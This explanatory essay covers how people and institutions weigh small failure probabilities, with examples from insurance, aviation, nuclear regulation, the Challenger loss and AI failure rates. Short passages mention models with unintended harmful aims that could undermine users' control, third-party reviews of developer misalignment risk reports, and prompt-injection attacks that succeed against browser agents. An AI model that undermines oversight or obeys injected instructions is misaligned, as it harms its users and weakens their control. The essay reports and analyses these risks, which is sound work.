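The best-known claim that experts are more biased than students concerns framing. In the standard problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between a programme that saves 200 for sure and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Other participants see the same options described as deaths, with either 400 people dying for sure or a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. The probabilities are the same in both versions, so a difference in choices suggests a change in reference point and is little evidence of how people weight a 1% risk.

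*Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, an earlier study by Reyna and others, used 30 problems of this kind. The wording affected intelligence agents more than students, and the agents were more confident in their choices. Jarrett (2013), in *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*, reports that the sample was 63 students, 54 other adults and 36 agency employees, a few of whom were administrators. Because the study included so few agents, the result needs support from other professions.

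Larger studies of other professions found effects about as big as those in ordinary samples. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and its supporting materials compare 154 of them with 1,557 citizens on the disease problem. Reyna and colleagues gave their accountants and students both the disease problem and a business version. The table shows how many people chose the gamble.

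| Group | Worded as gains | Worded as losses | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 42% | 78% | 36 |
| Students | 30% | 65% | 35 |
| Members of parliament | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| Citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 |

The business problem produced slightly smaller effects than the disease problem for both accountants and students, so the accountants' familiarity with the subject did not make them less susceptible.

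Reyna and colleagues explain both framing and the Allais paradox by gist, the simple meaning that people take from a set of numbers. People read a sure million as "some money" and the gamble as "some money or none". When both options can leave them with nothing, the gist is the same, so they choose by the amounts. If this is right, a professional might read both a 1% and a 0.1% failure rate as "it can fail", and care much more about reaching zero than about a tenfold reduction from 1% to 0.1%.

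Evidence on loss aversion among finance professionals is mixed. Private bankers and fund managers are generally risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses, as prospect theory predicts. But they are less loss averse than people in most laboratory studies, and a substantial minority largely ignore losses. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, describes experiments by Haigh, List and Alevy in which 54 Chicago traders showed more myopic loss aversion than students. This means that seeing an investment's results more often reduced its appeal more for the traders than for the students. A manager who hears about each wrong order immediately may likewise judge an AI agent more harshly than one who sees a yearly total.

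The disposition effect is the tendency to sell investments that have gained value sooner than those that have lost it. Researchers often treat it as a sign that investors use the purchase price as a reference point, but among professionals it may have other causes. *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* (2025) separately measured risk attitudes, ambiguity attitudes and beliefs in 237 finance professionals. About a third showed the effect, mainly because they changed their beliefs too little after new information. *When the disposition effect proves to be rational* (Guenther and Lordan, 2023) studied 193 professional traders and found an effect consistent with seeking profit, since selling after a rise is a good strategy when a price tends to return to its average.

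### How an AI failure rate differs from a trader's gamble

Professionals seem most likely to weight probabilities linearly when they often face the same kind of gamble, see the results quickly and routinely calculate. Options traders meet all these conditions. The accountants had the numerical training but not the daily gambles, and they showed the usual certainty effect. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different tasks and people who already think in expected values may be more likely to become traders. In the experiment by Jessup and colleagues, seeing results reduced the weight of small probabilities, which supports the role of feedback more directly.

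Reading an AI failure rate meets few of these conditions. A manager may approve only a handful of systems in a career, and the stated rate may not apply to the manager's own cases. Feedback is also least informative when failures are rare and expensive. Suppose two companies each pay $3 an order for a check that catches every failure, and each places 1,000 orders a year:

| Failure rate | Cost of a failure | Expected loss per order | Chance that the check covers its cost in a year |
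|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | $2 | 8% |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $2 | 26% |

On average, the check costs each company $1,000 a year more than it saves. At the 1% rate, the check covers its $3,000 cost only if it catches at least 15 failures, so most managers will soon see that it costs too much. At the 0.1% rate, two failures are enough, and about a quarter of managers will end the year believing the check was a good purchase.

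People can apply a habit of calculation to a new decision more easily than they can apply years of feedback. Carla can multiply 1% by $200 the first time she sees an AI agent. A radiologist who reads that a tool misses 1% of tumours can't do this as easily, because there is no agreed dollar value for a missed tumour. None of the experiments above tested doctors or engineers, or gave professionals an AI's error rate, so it is only a guess that professionals would respond to one as accountants respond to a 1% chance of winning nothing.

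## How institutions decide about small failure probabilities

Ben takes his 1% risk with his own money, one shop at a time. A large company using the same kind of agent runs it so often that failures can become a predictable cost. The company may also have rules that determine whether it accepts the risk, regardless of how anyone feels about it, and the manager who signs the contract is spending somebody else's money. A model of one person's choice therefore fits many companies badly, though it fits better when all the failures would happen at once or one executive decides alone.

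### A million calls a year

Suppose a company makes one million calls a year to an AI service that fails on 0.1% of them, and each failure costs $50. The expected cost is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × $50 = $50,000. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is

$50 × √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ $1,600

In about 95 years out of 100, the cost will fall between $47,000 and $53,000. The company can budget for failures as a routine expense. How it weights small probabilities hardly matters, because a yearly cost of about $50,000 is nearly certain.

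A customer who makes a single call and bears the loss also has an expected cost of 5 cents, but will lose either nothing or $50. On the 1992 curve, the customer would pay up to about 22 cents to avoid that risk. A million such customers would together pay up to about $220,000 for protection that costs about $50,000 to provide. The company could sell them a guarantee at 10 cents a call and keep about half of the revenue.

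A company benefits from pooling its risks only if someone looks at the total risk. If 50 managers each approve one small use of AI and judge its risk separately, each may pay too much for protection, as 50 shop owners would.

### When one fault hits every call

The $1,600 figure depends on calls failing independently, but calls to an AI service often go through the same model, so a faulty update can break all of them, and an attack that works on one may work on the rest. The table keeps the failure rate at 0.1% and changes only how much the failures cluster.

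| How failures arrive | Expected cost per year | Standard deviation | Chance of a year without failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each call fails independently | $50,000 | $1,600 | Practically zero |
| Each day has a 0.1% chance that all its calls fail | $50,000 | $83,000 | 69% |
| Each year has a 0.1% chance that all its calls fail | $50,000 | $1.6 million | 99.9% |

One bad day costs about $137,000. Most years have none, so a manager who judges the service by last year's results will usually conclude that its failures cost nothing.

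Failures don't have to be this closely linked to upset the budget. If any two calls have a correlation of r, the standard deviation grows by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of calls. With a million calls and a correlation of just 0.001, the factor is about 32, and the standard deviation rises from $1,600 to $50,000. A developer could easily miss a correlation that small in testing. Making more calls doesn't help much either, because from that point the uncertainty grows almost as fast as the expected cost.

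In the last row of the table, the company has a 0.1% chance of losing $50 million. This is the single customer's gamble with a loss a million times larger. If the executives follow the 1992 curve, they will pay $220,000 to avoid it, the same amount the million customers would have paid together. They may also have a better reason to pay, because the loss would bankrupt a company with $20 million in the bank.

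### What insurers charge for a vague risk

An insurer must be able to pay in a bad year, so its price depends on whether failures tend to happen together as well as on the expected loss, here $50,000 a year. Suppose its investors want a 10% annual return on the money it holds in reserve. If calls fail independently, a reserve of $5,000 beyond the expected loss is nearly always enough, and the premium is about $50,500. To cover three bad days in one year, the insurer needs a reserve of roughly $360,000 and must charge about $86,000. To cover the failure of every call in a year, it needs about $50 million. Even if nobody at the insurer overweights small probabilities, it must then charge about $5 million, 100 times the expected loss.

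Insurers usually avoid such prices by holding many unrelated policies that share one reserve. That works less well for AI if the policyholders all depend on the same few models.

Not knowing the failure rate has a similar effect. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.18%. The chance that any one call fails is still 0.1%. But an insurer of a million calls will pay about $10,000 if the rate is low and about $90,000 if it is high, so the standard deviation is about $40,000 even though the calls fail independently at either rate. Pooling can't remove this risk because all the calls share the same unknown rate.

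Insurance professionals charge more when the probability of a loss is ambiguous. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989), Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther asked people, including professional actuaries, to price insurance either as buyers or as insurers. When a loss was improbable, both sides set higher prices if its probability was ambiguous, and the insurers raised theirs more. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros later surveyed underwriters, the people who decide which risks an insurer accepts, about earthquakes, leaking underground tanks and an unnamed risk. They wanted higher premiums when the probability was ambiguous, and the highest when the size of the loss was also uncertain.

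These answers fit the arithmetic above, but the surveys can't show how much of the extra premium was a sensible charge for shared risk and how much was dislike of a vague number. The premiums were also hypothetical, and a real insurer that charges too much will lose customers to a competitor.

An insurer can also refuse the risk. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to almost any use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

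An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. A small average failure rate would not reassure an insurer worried about such correlated failures, because the rate doesn't show how many customers would have losses at the same time.

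Other insurers saw a business opportunity. In 2025 the company Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy compares two measured rates, which makes it easier to price than one that depends on the vague question of whether the AI is safe.

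### Fixed limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators of dangerous technologies often set a limit on the probability of failure instead of leaving each decision to someone's judgment. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator for manufacturers of large airplanes, sets stricter limits for failures with worse effects:

| Effect of the failure | Accepted probability per flight hour |
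|---|---|
| Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident statistics and a guessed round number. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems were thought to cause about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the aim was to reduce that to less than one. A large aircraft was assumed to have 100 possible failures that could kill people, so each was allowed a hundredth of the target rate, or one per billion flight hours.

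A regulatory limit weights probabilities very differently from prospect theory's weighting curve. If the limit is 1 in a billion, a manufacturer that cuts the chance of a catastrophic failure from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million removes 90% of the expected deaths but still doesn't meet the limit. Once it does, the regulator gives it no credit for reducing the chance further. Under both expected loss and the weighting curve, every reduction would count as an improvement.

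A limit of one failure per billion flight hours is too low to test directly. By the rule of 3/n, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a failure. It can instead combine systems that fail independently. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both systems, they will fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times more often than the limit allows.

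The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, with narrow exceptions for events that are almost physically impossible. It also considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough.

A company that has one AI check another also needs to be cautious about assuming that their errors are independent. If an agent gets 1% of orders wrong and an independent checker misses 1% of those errors, one order in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If both run on the same model and the checker repeats half of the agent's mistakes, one order in 200 does.

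The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies its main numerical benchmark less strictly. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts how the commissioners decided in 1990 that a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year was a useful benchmark for judging regulations. They did not make it a requirement for individual plants, because estimates of such small risks were too uncertain. A fleet of 100 reactors exactly at the benchmark would average one damaged core per century.

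In 1980, an advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people, using a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. Applied as an exponent, this makes one accident with 100 early deaths count as about 251 deaths. The adjustment applies to the size of the accident and leaves its probability unchanged. By contrast, prospect theory's value function has an exponent of 0.88, which makes the hundredth death count for less than the first. The two numerical health objectives that the NRC adopted in 1986 give no extra weight to large accidents.

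### Risk limits for AI

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that AI developers also set limits on the probability and severity of harm. A developer might decide, for example, that its model must have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster of a given size. But the researchers think estimates of such probabilities are still too unreliable for developers to base release decisions directly on them. They suggest using the limits to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, such as a certain level of help with building weapons, and then testing models for those capabilities.

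This is probably the best use of such numbers for now. Aviation regulators had decades of accident data, and manufacturers can often break an airplane into parts with known failure rates. A developer has neither kind of data for a model that tries to undermine its users' control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify.

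Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the possibilities in its main claims as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". The FAA uses similar phrases, but its "extremely improbable" means about one in a billion per flight hour. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models with harmful aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reader can't tell from the words alone whether the estimated risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

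### Blame for a visible failure

A manager may reject a good AI system because she would personally suffer if it failed. Suppose the system would earn her company an average of $100,000 a year after all losses and bring her a $1,000 bonus, but there is a 1% chance of a public failure that would make her lose her job, which is worth $300,000 to her. She turns the system down because her expected loss from a public failure is $3,000, more than her bonus. She weights the 1% chance correctly, though she would seem to overweight it if her choice were judged only by the company's expected profit.

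In *Misbehaving* (2015), the economist Richard Thaler describes asking 23 executives from one company whether they would make an investment with an even chance of earning $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three said yes. The chief executive wanted all 23 investments. If they were independent, together they would have had less than a 5% chance of losing money. But each executive could expect modest praise for a success and might be fired for a failure.

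Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019) surveyed 950 managers in public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager thinks one option is best for the organization but chooses another for self-protection. Most of the managers reported at least one defensive decision among their ten most important decisions. The true share may be higher, since most people dislike admitting this.

A legal claim over a single AI failure can attract more attention than the sum at stake would suggest. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him, and the case made news around the world. A company that estimates the expected cost of such failures by multiplying their probability by C$800 will leave out most of the cost, including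 the effect of bad publicity.

Fear of blame can also lead managers to accept a risk. If every competitor uses the same AI service, a manager who adopts it can point to those competitors after a failure, while one who refuses may have to explain why the company fell behind. Companies that copy each other to avoid blame end up depending on the same model, which can make their failures more correlated.

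### Decisions by committee

A majority vote often strengthens the most common bias among a committee's members instead of cancelling it out. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, about 80% of choices involving a small chance of loss were risk averse. If each member of a five-person committee has an 80% chance of voting for the safe option and they vote independently, the committee will choose it 94% of the time. If most people ignore the risk, and each member has a 40% chance of voting to buy protection, the committee will buy it 32% of the time.

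Real committees talk before they vote. Shupp and Williams (2008), in *Risk Preference Differentials of Small Groups and Individuals*, compared what individuals and groups of three would pay for lotteries with different chances of winning. The groups' prices varied less than the individuals'. Groups were more cautious than individuals when winning was unlikely and tended to be less cautious when it was likely. Both differences are opposite to the fourfold pattern for gains, so discussion seems to have weakened that pattern.

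However, Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999) tested groups on the common ratio effect and found their choices no more consistent with expected utility than those of individuals. Perhaps discussion helps people put a price on a gamble but does little to reduce the appeal of certainty. Both experiments used gains rather than losses, and Shupp and Williams tested no chance below 10%, so neither closely matches the decision of a board considering a 0.1% failure rate.

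Committees can also misjudge a risk because of who speaks first. If a senior director opens by calling the risk negligible, colleagues who disagree may keep quiet. Five votes then carry little more information than one because they aren't independent. A million calls to one faulty model give little protection for the same reason.

### Disputes over the number itself

Before an institution can weigh a probability, its members have to agree on what it is. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman investigated how NASA had judged the risk. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day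 for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

His figures for the main engines alone show that the disagreement wasn't simply between engineers and managers:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

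Feynman made a rough estimate from test records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting the problems NASA already knew about.

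Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. NASA could learn very little about the failure rate from the 24 earlier successes, since a shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of failure per flight would complete 24 flights in a row 79% of the time. But once the loss is included, the record is almost 800 times more likely at the engineers' rate of 1 in 100 than at the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000. Someone who had thought the managers' figure 100 times more plausible before the first flight should therefore have switched to favoring the engineers' by about eight to one. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

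A thousandfold disagreement about a probability can easily matter more than how people weight that probability. On the 1992 curve, a manager who believes the estimate of 1 in 100,000 gives it a weight of about 0.0004. That is 35 times the stated probability, but only about a 28th of the engineers' 1%. Prelec's curve would raise the weight to about 0.007, so overweighting could in principle have made up for most of the underestimate, though there is no sign of this in NASA's behaviour.

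Feynman also describes how NASA gradually relaxed its standards. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any erosion. Officials wrote of "a safety factor of three" because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth that caused a seal to fail in an experiment. Feynman compares this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked.

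Under the FAA's rules, a cracked turbine blade counted as an engine failure. NASA could say that no shuttle engine had failed by counting only blades that broke completely. A limit on the failure rate gives an organization a reason to redefine failure, so whoever enforces the limit also has to control the definition. An AI developer, for example, could lower its reported failure rate by no longer counting mistakes that users correct.

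Outside reviewers have questioned how AI developers support their claims about small risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

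A company that noted only the agreement on "low" would miss how soon that rating could become outdated. If the risk is low because a model isn't capable enough to do great harm, the next model may need a new assessment even if its safeguards are identical. Neither a single probability nor a decision weight computed from it shows why the risk is low.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Their conclusions are therefore better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about the size of the risk.

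In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI models automating research and development was very low. In November, after its reviewers had seen extensive private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. So even when a developer has set a limit in advance, people can disagree about whether a model has passed it.

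### One executive, one decision

Prospect theory should best predict an institution's choice when one person decides once, using a stated rate that she believes. Suppose the owner of a small firm is considering an AI payroll system with a 1% chance of a fault during the year that would cost $200,000. She has no other risks to pool it with, no regulator sets a limit, and as the owner she can't pass the blame to anyone. Protection against the fault is worth $2,000 to her based on expected loss and about $5,100 based on the 1992 curve.

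She will probably pay more than $2,000, but the predicted $5,100 may be too high, because the coffee-mill executives in List and Mason's experiment paid less than the curve predicts in every case. She is unlikely to learn quickly from experience, since she has about a 90% chance of going a decade without the fault.

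## How AI developers can state the chance of failure

A developer that publishes a failure rate should state how many failures to expect in a fixed number of uses, what kind of use the figure covers and what harm a failure can cause. The same probability seems larger in some formats than in others. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on medical risks. It is stronger on how likely people think an event is than on how they then act, so developers should test any wording on their own customers.

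### Percentages and "1 in X"

With Anthropic's improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks on its browser agent succeeded when the agent ran on the model Opus 4.5, and 2.4% when it ran on Haiku 4.5. Anthropic could also have written these rates as "1 in 71" and "1 in 42", or as "14 in 1,000" and "24 in 1,000". The "1 in X" format is the hardest to compare because the safer model has the larger number. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, a review of research on how patients read probabilities, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) found that people calculate more accurately when rates share a denominator.

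"1 in X" also makes a risk seem larger. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) rates the evidence for this as strong, since 16 of 22 findings showed the effect. *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) pooled 11 comparisons with 1,131 people and found a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. This means the average person who reads "1 in 12" sees the risk as higher than about 66% of those who read "10 in 120". The effect isn't reliable in every sample, though, since it was not statistically significant in three of the 2014 paper's five replications.

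The format can also affect decisions, but less. In *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, Sirota and Juanchich (2019) asked 1,912 British adults to imagine deciding whether to travel to Kenya despite a risk of malaria, or whether to take steroids despite their side effects. The odds ratio for the decision between formats was 1.32, which would turn an even split into about 57% to 43%.

The evidence is less clear on whether people respond differently to percentages and rates per 100 or 1,000. Ancker and colleagues found no difference in perceived probability between these formats. But the experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that perceived risk was 11 percentage points higher for "x in 100" than for a percentage, 13 points higher for "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher for "1 in x". These differences may shrink when the risk is as low as 0.1%, as many AI failure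 rates are.

A whole number of failures per 1,000 is probably the best default. It avoids the "1 in X" format and lets the shop owner compare two agents without dividing. If some rates are much smaller, the developer can state them all per 100,000. OpenAI's forecast of about 9 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns could then appear on the same scale as other violations.

In a large study that Ancker and colleagues describe, people remembered whole percentages best and did worse with each added digit. They also trusted percentages most when the figures had no more than one decimal place. This seems to conflict with Kim, Giroux and Lee's finding that people preferred an algorithm's recommendations when the numbers were more precise. Even if precision impresses customers, "about 2 in 1,000" is easier to use than "0.21%", and the test used to estimate the failure rate is unlikely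 to justify the second digit.

### The failure rate beside the success rate

OpenAI could truthfully describe its results for indirect prompt injection as an 18-fold fall in the failure rate or as a 99.79% resistance rate. A company has a reason to cite the fall if it wants to advertise an improvement, and the resistance rate if it wants to calm worried customers. A rule against false statements would allow both.

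People judge the odds differently depending on whether they read the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't. In all 11 findings that Ancker and colleagues collected on good outcomes, such as a vaccine working, the outcome seemed more likely when people read the chance that it would happen. The same was true in four of eight findings on bad outcomes. People were also less willing to accept a treatment after reading that 10% of patients have side effects than after reading that 90% don't.

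*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports two randomized trials in which positive or negative wording had no effect on how well people understood health information. Stating a success rate can therefore make a service more attractive without leaving customers less informed. In the AI experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, describing systems by their accuracy slightly raised trust but didn't clearly change which system people chose.

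Wording may also affect what people blame when something goes wrong. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which everyone took a placebo. Of those who read the usual list of side effects, 54.5% attributed symptoms to the tablet, compared with 39.2% of those who read how many people don't get side effects. An owner who has read about an agent's failures might likewise blame it for a supplier's mistake.

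Developers can most simply give both numbers, as in "Of 1,000 attacks, about 2 succeed and 998 fail." It is unclear whether this cancels the effect of framing, but it stops the developer from choosing which number the reader sees. If the system sometimes declines to answer, the reader also needs the number of unanswered questions. For o4-mini on OpenAI's factual test, the statement would be "240 right, 750 wrong and 10 unanswered in 1,000 questions".

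### A period that matches use

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends stating the time interval and the group that a number describes. Readers can't tell from "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" whose chance it is or over how long, but they can from "Every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes."

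For the shop owner, a 1% failure rate per order means an 18% chance of at least one wrong order in a week of 20 orders, and about ten wrong orders in a year of 1,000. Stating the chance over a longer period could reduce overweighting without changing any facts. The 1992 loss curve gives a 1% chance four times its proper weight, but an 18% chance only about 1.3 times. Over 46 orders, the chance of at least one failure is about 37%, which the curve weights at almost exactly 0.37. The longer period may also lead an owner who would dismiss 1% as negligible to take the risk seriously.

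This is a prediction from the probability weighting curve, and the direct evidence for it is weak. Ancker and colleagues found one study in which a lifetime risk of heart disease seemed much larger to people than a ten-year risk. But the lifetime figure was in fact larger, so people may have read it correctly. Stating the chance of "at least one" failure also leaves out how many failures to expect.

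A developer can also mislead customers by expressing a failure rate as a length of time. In another study in the review, people felt less threatened by a "1 in X" risk when they also read that it amounted to one case every 3,500 years. An agent that fails on 1% of orders will fail about once every eight years for a customer who places one order a month. Advertising "one mistake every eight years" would be accurate for that customer but badly wrong for a shop that places 20 orders a week. The developer should state failures per 1,000 orders and let customers enter how many orders they place to see how many failures to expect.

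### Comparison with a person or an older system

A customer may understand a failure rate of "10 in 1,000" and still not know whether it is good. Alzheimer Europe's *Using numerical comparisons to help patients make choices* (2026) summarizes advice from Ellen Peters and Nadine Jennings to put an unfamiliar medical number next to one that people can relate to. For an AI agent, the natural comparison is the failure rate of the person or software that would otherwise do the work.

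Comparing a risk with other risks seems to have little effect on how worried people are overall. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that adding the chance of another event, such as a car accident, doesn't change how likely a disease seems. Kunreuther and colleagues found that detailed comparisons helped people distinguish very small risks. These findings are compatible because a comparison can make one risk seem larger and another smaller while leaving the average unchanged.

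The choice of comparison can make a product look better. Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 1.4% looks like a tenfold improvement on the 13.8% that Anthropic measured for an older model, Sonnet 4, without safeguards. With the same improved safeguards as Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4's rate was 2.0%, so most of the difference comes from the safeguards. Anthropic published all of these figures, but an advertisement would have room for only one comparison.

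A comparison with a person also has to include what the mistakes cost. Suppose the shop's employee gets 30 of 1,000 orders wrong and the agent gets 10 wrong. The employee's mistakes cost $50 each, because a supplier usually notices them, while the agent's cost $200 each. Mistakes then cost an average of $1.50 an order with the employee and $2 with the agent. A developer who advertised "three times fewer mistakes than a person" would be right, but the owner would lose more money to mistakes after switching to the agent.

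### Why "very rare" is not enough

European guidelines from 1998 give drug companies five terms for the frequency of side effects. "Very rare" means that a side effect affects at most one patient in 10,000. Patients read these terms very differently. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled studies that asked people to put a number on such words:

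| Term | European meaning | Average interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | More than 10% | 60% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% |

On average, people read "rare" as at least 100 times more frequent than the guidelines intend. A few very high guesses could inflate this average, as individual answers ranged from 0% to 80%, but most people do overestimate such terms. In *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets*, Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017) asked 1,003 adults in England how many of 10,000 patients would have a side effect. When the side effect was mild, 62% to 77% of people gave answers from 11 to 1,000 for each low-probability term, including "very rare", for which the correct answer was no more than one.

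Webster and colleagues also found that people gave nearly the same answers for "uncommon", "unlikely" and "low chance". They suggest that people reduce all such terms to "likely" or "not likely", so adding a word like "very" has little effect.

Translating numbers into words also works poorly. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, Cheung, Wee and Thumboo (2010) asked people to choose the term from European guidelines that best described a given frequency. For 1 in 20,000, 42% chose the correct term, "very rare". For 1 in 4,000, only 24% chose the correct term, "rare", and 34% chose "uncommon".

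A notice that an AI agent "rarely" gets an order wrong could frighten customers more than the actual rate would. If the actual rate is 1% and a wrong order loses $200, an owner who reads "rarely" as 10% expects to lose $20 an order instead of $2. The developer can correct this overestimate by publishing the actual rate.

Stating the chance of failure as a number, without a verbal label, works best. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who read words with numbers, especially when the probability was low. But a verbal label can distort people's estimates even when they also see a number. In a trial of 339 people that Yang and colleagues describe, participants gave higher estimates for every side effect when a verbal label accompanied the numerical range.

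In 10 of the 12 patient samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, a majority preferred numbers, either alone or with words. Developers sometimes state the chance of failure in words instead of numbers because they think customers dislike numbers, but this evidence suggests they may be wrong.

### Ranges for uncertain rates

A single failure rate can seem more certain than the test behind it. Anthropic's tests used about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each combination of model and safeguards. With 2,200 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.9% to 1.9% for a measured rate of 1.4%, and about 1.4% to 2.6% for a rate of 2.0%. These intervals overlap, so the ranking of Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4 with the new safeguards could be due to chance.

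The real uncertainty is probably larger. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, so 2,200 attempts may cover only 22 environments, and an attack that works once in an environment may well work there again. If any two attempts in the same environment have a correlation of 0.05, the range widens by a factor of √(1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 2.4, and runs from roughly 0.2% to 2.6%.

Developers may worry that a range will alarm customers, but the evidence that Ancker and colleagues collected is mixed. In five of 12 findings that compared a single number with a range or another display of uncertainty, people saw the risk as larger or more worrying when they were shown the uncertainty. The other seven findings showed no difference. There were too few studies to tell whether ranges affect trust.

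A developer should publish a range for the failure rate when the range could change a customer's decision. For example, a shop owner may be deciding whether to buy a $3 check that is worth buying only if the failure rate is above 1.5%. The owner can skip the check if the range is 0.8% to 1.2%. A range of 0.2% to 2.6% includes rates on both sides of 1.5%, so the owner has reason to run a trial or limit the size of orders. The developer also has to explain in words that it may have tested the wrong kind of order, because neither range accounts for that.

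### The cost of a failure

Two agents with the same failure rate and the same expected loss can require different precautions. Suppose each gets ten of 1,000 orders wrong. The first agent's mistakes cost $200 each. Nine of the second agent's mistakes cost $20 each, and the tenth costs $1,820 because the agent orders far too much stock. Both agents lose $2 an order on average, but a business owner can prevent most of the second agent's losses by requiring approval for large orders. If the developer reports only the failure rate, the owner can't tell that this precaution would help.

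Stating how serious a failure is can also change how likely it seems, but a number leaves people much less room to guess than a word like "rare" does. In the survey by Webster and colleagues, people gave every verbal term a lower probability when it described severe side effects than when it described mild ones. The difference was fairly small in the pooled data from Andreadis and colleagues, where people took "rare" to mean about 10% for a severe event and 14% for a mild one.

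A vivid example can make readers overestimate the chance of failure. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that stories about people who had a side effect make that side effect seem more likely. If a developer describes how an agent sent a customer's medical records to a stranger, readers will understand what can go wrong but may also think that it happens often. A table showing the number of failures per 1,000 uses at each level of severity is duller but probably more accurate.

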